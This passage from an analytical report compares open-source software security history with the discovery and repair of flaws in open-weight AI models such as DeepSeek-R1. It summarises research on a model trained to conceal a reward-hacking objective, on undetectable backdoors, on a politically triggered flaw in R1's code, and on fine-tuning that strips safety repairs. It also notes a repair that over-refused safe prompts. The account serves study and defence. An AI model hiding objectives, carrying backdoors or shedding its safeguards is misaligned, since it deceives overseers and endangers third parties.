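| Firefox | 308 days | Shi and colleagues | Latest plausible release |
| Firefox | 1,082 days | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Weighted average of plausible dates |
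| Chromium | 585 days | Alexopoulos and colleagues | As above, with some known dates |
| Linux kernel | 1,364 days | Alexopoulos and colleagues | As above, with some known dates |
| OpenSSL | 2,509 days | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Weighted average of plausible dates |

The two figures for Firefox differ by a factor of more than three, at least partly because they use different rules for dating vulnerabilities. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a rule much like the one behind the lower figure, it underestimated lifetimes by nearly a year on average. Even on the lowest estimate, half of Firefox's vulnerabilities lasted longer than ten months in code that anyone could read.

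Every project in these studies is open, so they can't show whether openness makes flaws last longer or shorter. They do show that openness doesn't explain most of the variation in how long flaws last. Flaws in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, lasted four times as long on average as those in Chromium. Some of this gap reflects the age of the code, so Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against ranking projects by flaw lifetime.

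### Open and closed products compared

Unlike these studies, Schryen compared open and closed software. He chose eight open and nine closed products with similar functions, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, and looked up their published vulnerabilities in a US government database. The typical severity was 5.7 out of 10 for the open products and 6.8 for the closed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median open product had no patch for 17.6% of its published flaws, against 30.4% for the median closed one. Patching varied widely among vendors and even within one company, with Microsoft leaving 4% of flaws unpatched in Office 2003 and 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether its code was open, though no open product had a patching record as bad as the worst closed ones.

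With only 17 products, Schryen's tests could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. The database also includes only disclosed flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that vendors sometimes fix flaws silently, more often in proprietary software, so such a comparison may make closed products look better than they are. Schryen's result is still evidence against both the expectation that openness alone makes software much safer and the old worry that publishing source code mainly helps attackers.

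### Who looks, and whether more reviewers help

A small share of reporters accounts for most of the vulnerabilities reported in open-source software. In a 2021 study, Alexopoulos and colleagues traced 4,756 vulnerabilities in Linux, the Apache web server, the programming language PHP and Mozilla's programs to 2,193 people and organisations. About 20% of the reporters supplied about 80% of the reports. Around half of all reports came from people who gave an affiliation, and most reporters did not belong to the organisation behind the project. First-time reporters made a significant contribution every year, so these projects relied on newcomers as well as a core of dedicated specialists. The data cover only people who reported a flaw, so they can't be used to count those who searched and found nothing.

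Adding reviewers does not reliably make code safer. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) found that files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after controlling for file size. Meneely and a co-author had earlier found that Linux files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain one as files changed by fewer. These are correlations, and the most likely explanation is that more people work on difficult or important files, which also contain more mistakes. The Linux result also fits the weakest-link account of programming.

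Files were less likely to be vulnerable, however, if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (2016) reports that reviews of Chromium's code by more than two people seemed to find more security problems. This is compatible with the earlier finding that files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, because a larger group may catch more of the problems in a risky file and still leave it riskier than the average file. But even though Chromium requires people to review every change, only 1% of the reviewers' comments dealt with security.

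### Heartbleed and what money changed

The most famous failure of Linus's law involved OpenSSL, which encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its functions lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a message and asking for it back. The sender states the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and private encryption keys. A contributor submitted the faulty code at the end of 2011, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed and accepted it. The flaw reached users in March 2012 and became public, under the name Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014. It exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites, and the most visited of these installed the fix far sooner than the rest.

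The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL was found twice, independently, in the spring of 2014. Neel Mehta, a member of Google's security team, found it during a laborious audit of OpenSSL's code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it while improving a product that tests running software from the outside. All of them were paid specialists who did not work for OpenSSL. Mehta could audit the code because it was open, but Codenomicon's method might have worked on a closed program too.

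*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) describes how few people maintained OpenSSL before Heartbleed. The project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had nearly 1,500 unresolved issues and no policy for handling vulnerabilities. Routine checking had also lapsed. The developers had once used a commercial scanner that searches code for errors, but their records don't mention its results between January 2009 and May 2014. Regular use might not have caught Heartbleed, because such tools had trouble detecting flaws like it.

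After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund, backed by large technology companies, for software the internet depends on. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. They rewrote messy code, made reviews compulsory and adopted fuzzing. OpenSSL's current release had 42 automated tests at the time of Heartbleed and 152 in 2019.

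| | Before 2014 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Of the 91 vulnerabilities reported from 2014 to 2016, 86 were in publicly readable code written before Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a low count of reported vulnerabilities is weak evidence of security, because it may only mean that nobody is looking for them.

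OpenSSL's source code was equally public before and after April 2014, so openness cannot explain the sudden increase in discoveries. Money, staff and worldwide publicity arrived at about the same time, and a study of one project cannot separate their effects. Openness probably made the recovery easier, however. More than 550 people contributed code in the years after Heartbleed, compared with 51 before it, although most of the newcomers contributed only once. Google and the OpenBSD developers also made their own versions of OpenSSL from its code, which the owner of a closed product could have prevented.

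### The XZ backdoor

Unlike Heartbleed, the backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools, was deliberate. The attacker exploited the project's shortage of help. One volunteer had maintained XZ for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful contributions, while other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions. Two of these, released in February and March 2024, contained hidden code that would have let the attackers run commands on many Linux servers through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

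The attacker hid the malicious code from reviewers. Most of it was disguised as compressed test data, which reviewers don't normally read, and the instructions that activated it were in the downloadable packages but not in the public source code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL database developer with no connection to XZ, noticed in March that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ, worked out what was happening and published a warning on 29 March. By then the compromised versions had reached mainly test and preview editions of Linux.

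Supporters and critics of openness can both cite this case. Freund could trace a small oddity into another project's code without asking permission, and within days other specialists had publicly analyzed the backdoor. But an open project had also given control to a stranger, and two releases went out with the backdoor before anyone noticed it. Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, and nobody was paying him to keep XZ secure. No one can know how many similar attempts have gone undetected.

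The software record supports a weaker rule than Raymond's. Publishing code lets outsiders find flaws, but skilled people with time to search find most of them, occasionally helped by luck. Someone usually has to pay for that time, though AI systems that search code may lower the cost.

### From reading code to inspecting weights

This rule only partly applies to AI models, because nobody can read weights line by line. Source code usually has names and comments that explain what each part is for, and a history that shows who added each line and when. Weights have neither, and a single behaviour may depend on many of them. In this respect, a model is more like the disguised test data in XZ than the code around it.

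Someone who has a model's weights can test it in ways that an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot. They can run any number of tests without a developer suspending their account. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the answer, and use this to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also record the model's internal activity, look for patterns that accompany a behaviour, and alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes.

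An experiment at Anthropic suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps people find its flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the experiment does not show whether the weights or the data helped more. Outside researchers usually get an open model's weights without its training data, so they have more access than the team that failed but less than the teams that succeeded.

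A recent discovery gives a better idea of what outsiders can find in practice. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a flaw in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released that January. The model normally wrote code with security weaknesses in 19% of cases. That rate could rise considerably when the request mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, even though the subject had no bearing on the programming task. It was 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so it could be confident that the effect came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

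The finding also shows how discovering a flaw in a model differs from discovering one in software. Mehta could point to a missing check in OpenSSL, and any competent programmer could confirm it. CrowdStrike's evidence was a difference between two percentages, which it could establish only by running many requests and grading the results. Its researchers suspected that the difference was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, but outsiders could not determine the cause without the training data. The researchers also had to think of testing political subjects. A model may have any number of other triggers that nobody has thought to test, and reviewers cannot rule these out by reading the model file.

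Some flaws may be impossible to find by inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple models can hide a backdoor that no practical test will detect, even with full access to the weights. Language models are far more complicated, and the proof does not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in one. But it rules out any general guarantee that enough reviewers will find every flaw.

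The clearest lesson from software for models is that finding flaws takes funded, skilled attention. Although CrowdStrike is a large security company and DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most talked-about models in the world, this flaw took about ten months from the model's release to become public. An obscure model will attract fewer specialists, and a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked, as with OpenSSL before 2014.

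The developer of a closed model has some advantages in both finding and fixing flaws. Its staff have the training data as well as the weights, and because they can monitor all use of the model, they may recognise a fault that appears once in ten thousand conversations. People running downloaded copies could each encounter the same fault separately, many times over, before anyone saw a pattern. But a closed developer can overlook a flaw or keep quiet about it. Publishing the weights lets outsiders check for themselves, which is valuable even if only a few have the skill and money to do it.

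## How far open-source fixes reach the copies in use

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix. Open-source projects generally can't install it for them, so their history is the best available evidence of how many copies get fixed when updating is voluntary.

### The path of a fix

A security fix usually goes through five steps. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the project's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch and release a corrected version. The project publishes an advisory, and the flaw gets an identifying number on a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Distributors then put the corrected version into the packages that people install. These distributors include Linux distributions such as Debian, online registries of components, and companies that build the code into their own products.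 Last, whoever operates each system updates it.

The fix for Log4Shell, a flaw in the free component Log4j, took this route in late 2021. Log4j records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages written in Java. A feature added in 2013 let attackers run their own code on a machine by getting the right text into those records. The dates below come from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by a panel the government set up to study major cyber incidents.

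| Step | Who carries it out | Log4Shell in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder and the maintainers | 24 November: an engineer at Alibaba emails the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| Upstream patch | The maintainers | 5 December: the fix enters the public source code; 10 December: Apache releases version 2.15.0 |
| Identifier and advisory | The project, the CVE programme, vulnerability databases and government agencies | 10 December: the CVE number becomes public, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, urges users to update |
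| Packaging | Distributions, registries and makers of products that contain the code | Each vendor follows on its own schedule |
| Update | The operator | 17 December: CISA gives federal civilian agencies two weeks; other operators decide for themselves |

A few central bodies run most of this process. Apache decided what the fix would contain and when to release it. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity, which gave operators everywhere a common reason to treat it as urgent. Open-source software has therefore relied on central correction too. One team usually makes the fix, and other central bodies label and distribute it. The main difference from the developer of a closed model is that these bodies can't install the fix on somebody else's machine unless its operator has allowed automatic updates.

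Google's response to Heartbleed gives an idea of how long that last step can take. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, records that Google patched its own servers on 21 March, the day its researcher found the flaw. The public got a fix 17 days later. Google controlled its servers much as a closed developer controls its model, so it could patch them without anyone else's cooperation.

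The central steps can also go wrong. OpenSSL's developers warned several Linux distributions about Heartbleed less than a day before the announcement, while others, including Ubuntu, learned of it along with the public. Apache thought Log4j was too widely used for the flaw to stay secret, and wrote the fix in publicly visible code. On 9 December, a day before the official release, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board suspected, but could not confirm, that someone had worked out the flaw from a test version Apache had posted three days earlier. An open project risks revealing a flaw to attackers before users can install the fix, a risk a closed developer can avoid by putting the fix in place before anyone outside sees it.

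Severity ratings are often missing or late. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the National Vulnerability Database left about 65% of the open-source vulnerabilities published in 2025 without a score, and that the median wait for a score was 41 days. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main public registry of Java components, but it also sells its own vulnerability data, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps.

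### How fast operators fixed Heartbleed

Durumeric and colleagues tracked the spread of the Heartbleed fix by sending web servers a harmless malformed message, which vulnerable servers answered and corrected ones ignored. Their scans of the million most popular websites began two days after the announcement of 7 April 2014, so they could only estimate that 24% to 55% of encrypted sites were vulnerable at the start. They reached the lower figure by counting only sites with other features that first appeared in the faulty versions of OpenSSL, and the higher one by assuming that nearly every site offering the faulty function had been vulnerable.

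Operators of the most visited sites applied the fix first. After 22 hours only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none of the top 500 was. At that point, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, so operators had fixed somewhere between half and four-fifths of the affected sites. By 4 June only 3.1% were still vulnerable, so the fix had reached roughly 87% to 94% of the affected sites.

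Most of this progress came in the first two weeks, and the vulnerable share fell only slightly between 26 April and 4 June. About 450,000 of the top million sites used encryption, so some 14,000 were still vulnerable two months after one of the most publicised security warnings in the internet's history. The true number was probably a little higher, because the scanner sometimes reported a vulnerable server as safe.

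Across the whole internet, the vulnerable share of encrypted web servers fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same period. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. When several of these companies updated their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% within a day. A company that hosts an open-weight model for many customers could spread a correction in the same way.

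Heartbleed could leak a site's private encryption key, so a careful operator had to install the patch, create a new key and replace the old key's certificate. Within a month, operators had patched 73% of the servers that were still vulnerable on 9 April. Only 10% of the popular sites vulnerable on that date replaced their certificates in that time, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

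Attackers began trying to exploit Heartbleed before slower operators had patched their systems. On the networks that Durumeric and colleagues monitored, the first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. They found no sign of earlier attacks in the traffic records they had.

### What happened when researchers told the operators

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. Of these, 56% were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. The researchers left these devices out of their next experiment because administrators probably had no way to patch many of them. A fix in the upstream code doesn't help such devices until the manufacturer adapts it and offers an update.

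For most of the other machines, the researchers looked up the network's abuse contacts and randomly divided them into two groups. They emailed the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and advice on repairing them on 28 April, and did the same for the second on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. The second group caught up after its mailing, and both reached about 57% within a couple of weeks. These percentages include every contact who had fixed at least one listed machine, so the share of machines fixed may have been lower.

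The experiment shows that publicity alone had not led some willing operators to patch all their machines. Seventeen of the people who replied also answered a short survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed. Most often, they said they did not directly control the unpatched machines or their own scans had missed them. Seventeen cooperative volunteers can't represent everyone who ignored the email, but their answers suggest that operators who know about a fix and want it sometimes still leave machines unpatched.

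Later campaigns did worse. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) lists several that warned operators about other security problems. Two campaigns in 2016 and 2017 led to repairs in at most 18% and 20% of cases. Of two in 2024, one reached about 30%, and the other, which concerned systems that serve internet-connected devices, reached only 2.25%. The problems and the ways of counting differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable with one another or with Heartbleed's 57%. But Heartbleed's patching record is probably close to the best that voluntary updating can do, because Heartbleed had its own name and logo and was in the news for weeks, and most flaws get far less attention.

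### Log4Shell four years later

Log4Shell was harder to repair than Heartbleed because many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j. It often came inside another package, which might in turn be part of a larger product. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Log4j's maintainers had no "customer list" showing who used it. Security staff therefore had to search their own systems before they could fix anything. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on the response.

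People who updated Log4j at once had to update again, because researchers soon found more flaws and Apache released three further corrected versions by 28 December. Where no update was available, defenders blocked suspicious traffic, deleted the file that contained the faulty code or disconnected the machine. These measures gave more time to people who could not yet install a patch, and they resemble the downstream filters that someone running a flawed AI model might use.

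In July 2022 the Board found that many organisations had still not finished patching. It called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. But it found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It was cautious about this because many organisations did not collect data on such attacks and nobody had a complete count. Still, a large number of unpatched copies does not by itself show widespread harm.

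Soon after the Log4Shell flaw became public, nearly half of all Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, as ITPro reported in *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. By 2025 the share had fallen to 13%, according to Sonatype, but that was still more than 42 million downloads in a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* puts the share at 29% for India, 28% for China, 22% for Japan and 9% for the United States.

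These download figures do not measure how many machines are exposed. Companies often build their software automatically and fetch every component afresh each time, so one neglected project can account for thousands of downloads. The three largest cloud providers generate about 86% of all downloads from Maven Central. Conversely, a server set up in 2020 and never rebuilt adds nothing to the count. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* looks at software in use and reports that 87% of organisations had at least one known exploitable vulnerability in the services they were running, and that such vulnerabilities affected 40% of all services. Those figures cover every kind of vulnerability, and Datadog sells security software, but they also suggest that vulnerable software remains in wide use.

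Developers keep using vulnerable components mainly for reasons other than a lack of fixes. In an earlier edition of its annual report, Sonatype found that about 95% of downloads of vulnerable components had a safer version available and only about 0.5% had no fix at all. Some developers choose a version once and copy it from project to project for years. Others never chose the component because it came inside other software, and no team considers itself responsible for updating it. Upgrading can also take substantial work. Users of version 2.6 of commons-lang, a popular set of Java tools, must move to a new major version to get a fix, and older programs still rely on the old one.

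Maven Central still supplies the vulnerable versions of Log4j. Removing them would stop most new downloads, but it would also break the automatic builds of programs that specify exactly those versions. Hosts of AI models would face a similar choice over an old release that many products depend on. A central body may therefore be able to speed up a correction but have good reasons not to.

### Copies that have gone their own way

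Everyone who uses Log4j gets the same code from the same project. A fork is a copy of a project's code that other people can develop independently, which makes it the closest parallel in software to a derivative of an AI model. If someone forks a project after a flaw enters the code but before the project's developers fix it, the fork inherits the flaw and keeps it until someone applies the fix to the fork.

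In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) started from 7,162 projects with known vulnerabilities. They searched Software Heritage, a vast archive of public code and its history, for forks whose history included the change that introduced a flaw but not the change that fixed it. They found 2.2 million forks that had at some point contained a presumed vulnerable version of their own. In about 1.7 million of these, such a version was still the latest on at least one line of development.

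The 1.7 million forks are only suspected of missing a fix, and most of them probably matter little. Many are personal copies that nobody else uses, and only 1,364 passed the researchers' popularity test of more than 100 stars (a kind of bookmark) and more than ten forks of their own. Lefeuvre and colleagues then narrowed the search to serious flaws in recently active forks and examined 195 pairs of a fork and a flaw by hand. The fix was missing in 135 of them (69%). In the other 60, the maintainers had already made an equivalent repair that the search had not detected. Of thirteen replies from maintainers, nine confirmed the vulnerability and four rejected it. The researchers did not test whether attackers could exploit the flaws.

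The replies also help explain the missing fixes. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones repaired two flaws within days of hearing about them. Most who replied, however, acknowledged the problem but lacked the people to deal with it. Lefeuvre and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 13 of 16 forks of two blockchain projects had unpatched vulnerabilities.

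Even active forks can be slow to take in changes from the original project. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 3,820 forks of popular projects, each with recent work and at least 100 changes of its own. They measured how long these forks took to take in changes to the original, and counted a fork as lagging when it took longer than the average for the period. Among these slow cases, the median delay was 6.8 days, a tenth took more than about 29 days, and the longest took 714 days. The measurements cover changes of every kind, but only those that a fork eventually took in by the usual route, so they exclude fixes that never arrived.

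Fixes made in forks often fail to reach anyone else. The original projects accepted about 90% of the contributions that forks offered them, but the typical fork offered only about 7% of its changes. Many of the rest were customisations that nobody else would want, but some were security fixes. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 153 cases in which another project in the same family seemed to lack such a fix, and judged that 83 of them probably left a known vulnerability open. Their software had selected these cases as likely to be missing a fix, so the proportion does not apply to forks in general.

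The further a copy diverges from the original, the harder it is to patch. If a fork's developers have not touched the lines that a fix changes, their tools can usually apply it automatically. If they have rewritten or moved that code, someone who understands both versions has to work out where the fix belongs, adapt it and test the result. Lefeuvre and colleagues checked whether forks still contained the files that each fix had changed, and discarded 43% of the combinations of fork and fix because at least one file was gone. Such a fork may be safe because its developers removed the faulty code, or it may contain the same mistake somewhere else.

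Divergence also makes flaws harder to notice. Vulnerability databases identify affected versions mainly from the original project's history. A fork's later versions have their own identifiers, so someone who looks them up may find no warning. More than half of the presumed vulnerable versions in the study existed only in forks. PANDA, a tool for analysing how programs behave, began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and developed separately for over a decade, rarely taking in changes from the original. It still lacked the fix for a serious flaw listed in 2019, and the flaw's public record mentioned only QEMU.

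Sometimes an open-source project has no maintainer left to fix it. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in a family of Rust programming libraries for unpacking archive files. The most widely used, tokio-tar, no longer had an active maintainer and was not going to be patched, so its users had to switch to another fork. Zhu and colleagues report that many had kept using it without knowing that maintenance had stopped.

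### What the record implies for models

For user-side harm, this record is fairly encouraging. The busiest websites fixed Heartbleed within two days, so an ordinary person's exposure probably fell much faster than the number of vulnerable sites. If most people use an open-weight model through a few large hosts and popular apps, prompt updates by those companies could protect most users about as well as central correction would. People who rely on an unusual derivative would be worse off, especially if its maker no longer maintained it.

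The copies that stay unfixed are more worrying for third-party harm. Thousands of sites stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed although their operators had good reason to want the fix, and attackers could find those sites by scanning. Careless firms would similarly leave old models in their products. The record can't be used to predict what people who misuse a model would do, because they would not want the fix.

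Models are also harder to repair quickly than software because a correction usually can't be copied into derivatives the way a patch can. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed with a short check that distributors could add to the versions they already supplied. The maker of a derivative model may have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model.

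## Experiments on repairing released models

Repairers usually correct a language model by training it further on examples of better behaviour, which changes a very large number of weights by small amounts. They use training because the model has no faulty line they can rewrite, unlike the OpenSSL code that contained Heartbleed.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a corrected copy stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 1.3 terabytes. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones can give hundreds of billions of tiny differences, and no reviewer could tell from them how the corrected model will behave.

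The side effects of repairing a model are also harder to predict than those of patching software. A programmer can usually find out which parts of a program use the changed code. In a model, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training it to answer one kind of question differently may alter its answers to others, and the repairer has to test for this.

There is also no standard way to merge a model fix into derivatives. The developer of a software fork can often apply a fix easily because it changes lines they haven't touched. The maker of a derivative model can't rely on this, because fine-tuning can change weights anywhere in the model, and they get no warning when the fix conflicts with their own changes.

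### Forms of repair

The most thorough repair is a full retrained release, in which the developer trains the model further and publishes a complete new set of weights. DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528, in May 2025. NVIDIA lists scores that rose from 70.0% to 87.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 71.5% to 81.0% on a test of advanced science. The score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 30.1% to 27.8%. The release was more an upgrade than a safety fix, but it shows that even the original developer, with all its own data, can slightly weaken one ability while improving most others. It also left unchanged the derivatives that people had already built on the January weights.

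An adapter is a much smaller file than the model itself. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of them when the model runs. In a common design, low-rank adaptation, the model replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows deep, the adapter holds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The small size makes a fix easy to distribute, and users can remove the adapter if it causes trouble or if they want the old behaviour back.

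Someone who has both the original and the corrected weights can also subtract one from the other and add the difference to a derivative:

new derivative = old derivative + (corrected original − original)

This works only if the derivative has the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of weights. It also assumes that the effects of the two rounds of training add up. That is plausible if the derivative's maker changed the weights only slightly and trained on something unrelated to the fault. It is risky to assume this if both rounds changed the same behaviour, for instance if the fix teaches the model to refuse certain requests and the derivative's maker had taught it to refuse less.

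The narrowest repair edits a specific behaviour or belief, either by altering selected weights directly or through a short round of training. Researchers have proposed using such edits to give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures, so that its instructions would not work. Casper and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach. The new belief may not hold across different situations, the methods are hard to apply on a large scale, and changing one belief can disturb related ones. Edits can also interfere with other changes to the model, which is a particular worry for derivatives because other people have already modified them.

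### Three patches for DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders tried to repair two faults in DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. The model avoided subjects politically sensitive in China, and it often complied with dangerous requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company.

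DeepSeek gave its own model a milder assessment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when a separate risk control system was added. The released weights do not include that system, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to supply an equivalent to get the same level of safety. DeepSeek also warned that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections.

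Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, published a patched version of R1, called R1 1776, in February 2025. eWeek reported that Perplexity's staff wrote that they could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with its "bias and censorship". According to TAAFT's *R1 1776*, an entry in an AI tools directory, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with about 40,000 user prompts in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in which human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. Perplexity also reports that the patched model matched the original on several mathematics and reasoning tests.

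Perplexity retrained the model to remove refusals, not to add protection against misuse. Its customers saw those refusals as a defect, but someone else could use the same kind of retraining to remove refusals that protect third parties. The term "community patch" therefore covers both changes that add safeguards and changes that remove them, so anyone choosing between patched versions has to ask what each maker was trying to fix.

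Microsoft tried to repair both faults in a version called MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft report training it on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour from a public collection. They then put 3,300 prompts on blocked topics, in 11 languages, to MAI-DS-R1, Perplexity's R1 1776 and the original model. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% and R1 1776 answered 99.1%. They state that MAI-DS-R1 did 2.2 times as well as the original, which implies that the original answered fewer than half. A language model also graded the quality of the answers and rated MAI-DS-R1's above R1 1776's. Hassan and colleagues thought R1 1776's answers were sometimes templated and less relevant.

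To test safety, they used 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and had an automatic classifier judge the replies. MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as the original. The set covers copyright violations as well as weapons and cybercrime, and in one published example MAI-DS-R1 declined to print the lyrics of a Billy Joel song that the other two versions had supplied. Part of the improvement may therefore come from refusing copyright requests rather than dangerous ones, although Hassan and colleagues report gains in nearly every category. In *MAI DS R1*, the documentation published with the weights, Microsoft warns that the model can still produce unsafe content and may be vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and recommends that developers add content filters and monitoring.

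*RealSafe-R1* (2025) is an academic project that focused on dangerous requests. The version with the most detailed published comparison has 8 billion parameters and is based on one of the smaller models that DeepSeek made by training existing open-weight models on R1's outputs. On StrongREJECT, a test of how harmful a model's replies are, it scored 0.00 when the prompts contained no special tricks, while an earlier repair called SafeChain scored 0.19. It also did better than SafeChain on two mathematics tests, scoring 91.73 to 90.07 and 50.57 to 40.48.

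All three teams reported that their patched models kept all or nearly all of the original's reasoning ability, but each repair had a drawback that its headline figures did not show. In a test for excessive caution, RealSafe-R1 refused substantially more of the safe prompts than the original did, as well as more of the unsafe ones. Microsoft's testers found that R1 1776 did significantly worse than the original on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, a loss Perplexity had not mentioned. Openness helped here, because a competitor could download the patch, test it and publish the result. But Microsoft was promoting its own version, and the evidence for each patch comes mainly from its makers.

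None of the three teams could have known about CrowdStrike's later finding that some political subjects made R1's code less secure. Retraining the model on those subjects might have removed the flaw, reduced it or left it unchanged, and only testing each patched version again could show which.

Microsoft's patch did more for safety than Perplexity's, but it had few downloads by autumn 2025. An October copy of its page lists 284 downloads for the previous month, while a November copy of the page for Perplexity's R1 1776 lists 57,030, about 200 times as many. techfordev's *DeepSeek-R1*, a third-party listing, shows 3.9 million downloads for the original model but labels this an all-time total, so it isn't directly comparable with the monthly counts. These figures also leave out people who used the patched models through Microsoft's or Perplexity's own services, but they give no sign that the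 patches displaced the original.

Both large patches also started from the January weights. A user who wanted both the better reasoning of R1-0528 and Microsoft's safety training would have needed somebody to repeat the work on the new release. An easier experiment would have been to calculate the weight difference between MAI-DS-R1 and the original R1 and add it to R1-0528, but the result would have needed the same testing. That difference could not have been added to the 8-billion-parameter models, whose weights do not correspond to those of the full R1.

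### Whether repairs survive further training

People who adopt a repaired model often fine-tune it for their own work, which can weaken the repair. In an early demonstration from 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users do not intend this and the training data look harmless. A likely explanation comes from Jain and colleagues, who found in the same year that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which later training can easily disturb.

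In a newer experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on a safety fix made of adapters. They used circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving its processing of ordinary text alone. Placed at six layers of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the adapters initially suppressed its knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, with little harm to its other abilities. The fix rapidly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a standard collection of Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. A second version, with extra training against attempts to bring the knowledge back, failed in the same way.

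This result weakens the case for shipping corrections as small add-ons. A company could install such a fix in good faith, train the model on its own documents and end up with a model much like the unrepaired one. The experiment covered one kind of fix and one kind of knowledge in a fairly small model, so other add-ons may last longer. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a repaired model should repeat the safety tests afterwards, and many small firms don't have such tests.

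Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which merging a model with another, compressing it or removing some of its weights impaired its safety. These are among the most common ways of making a derivative, so repairing the upstream model does not guarantee that its derivatives will be safe.

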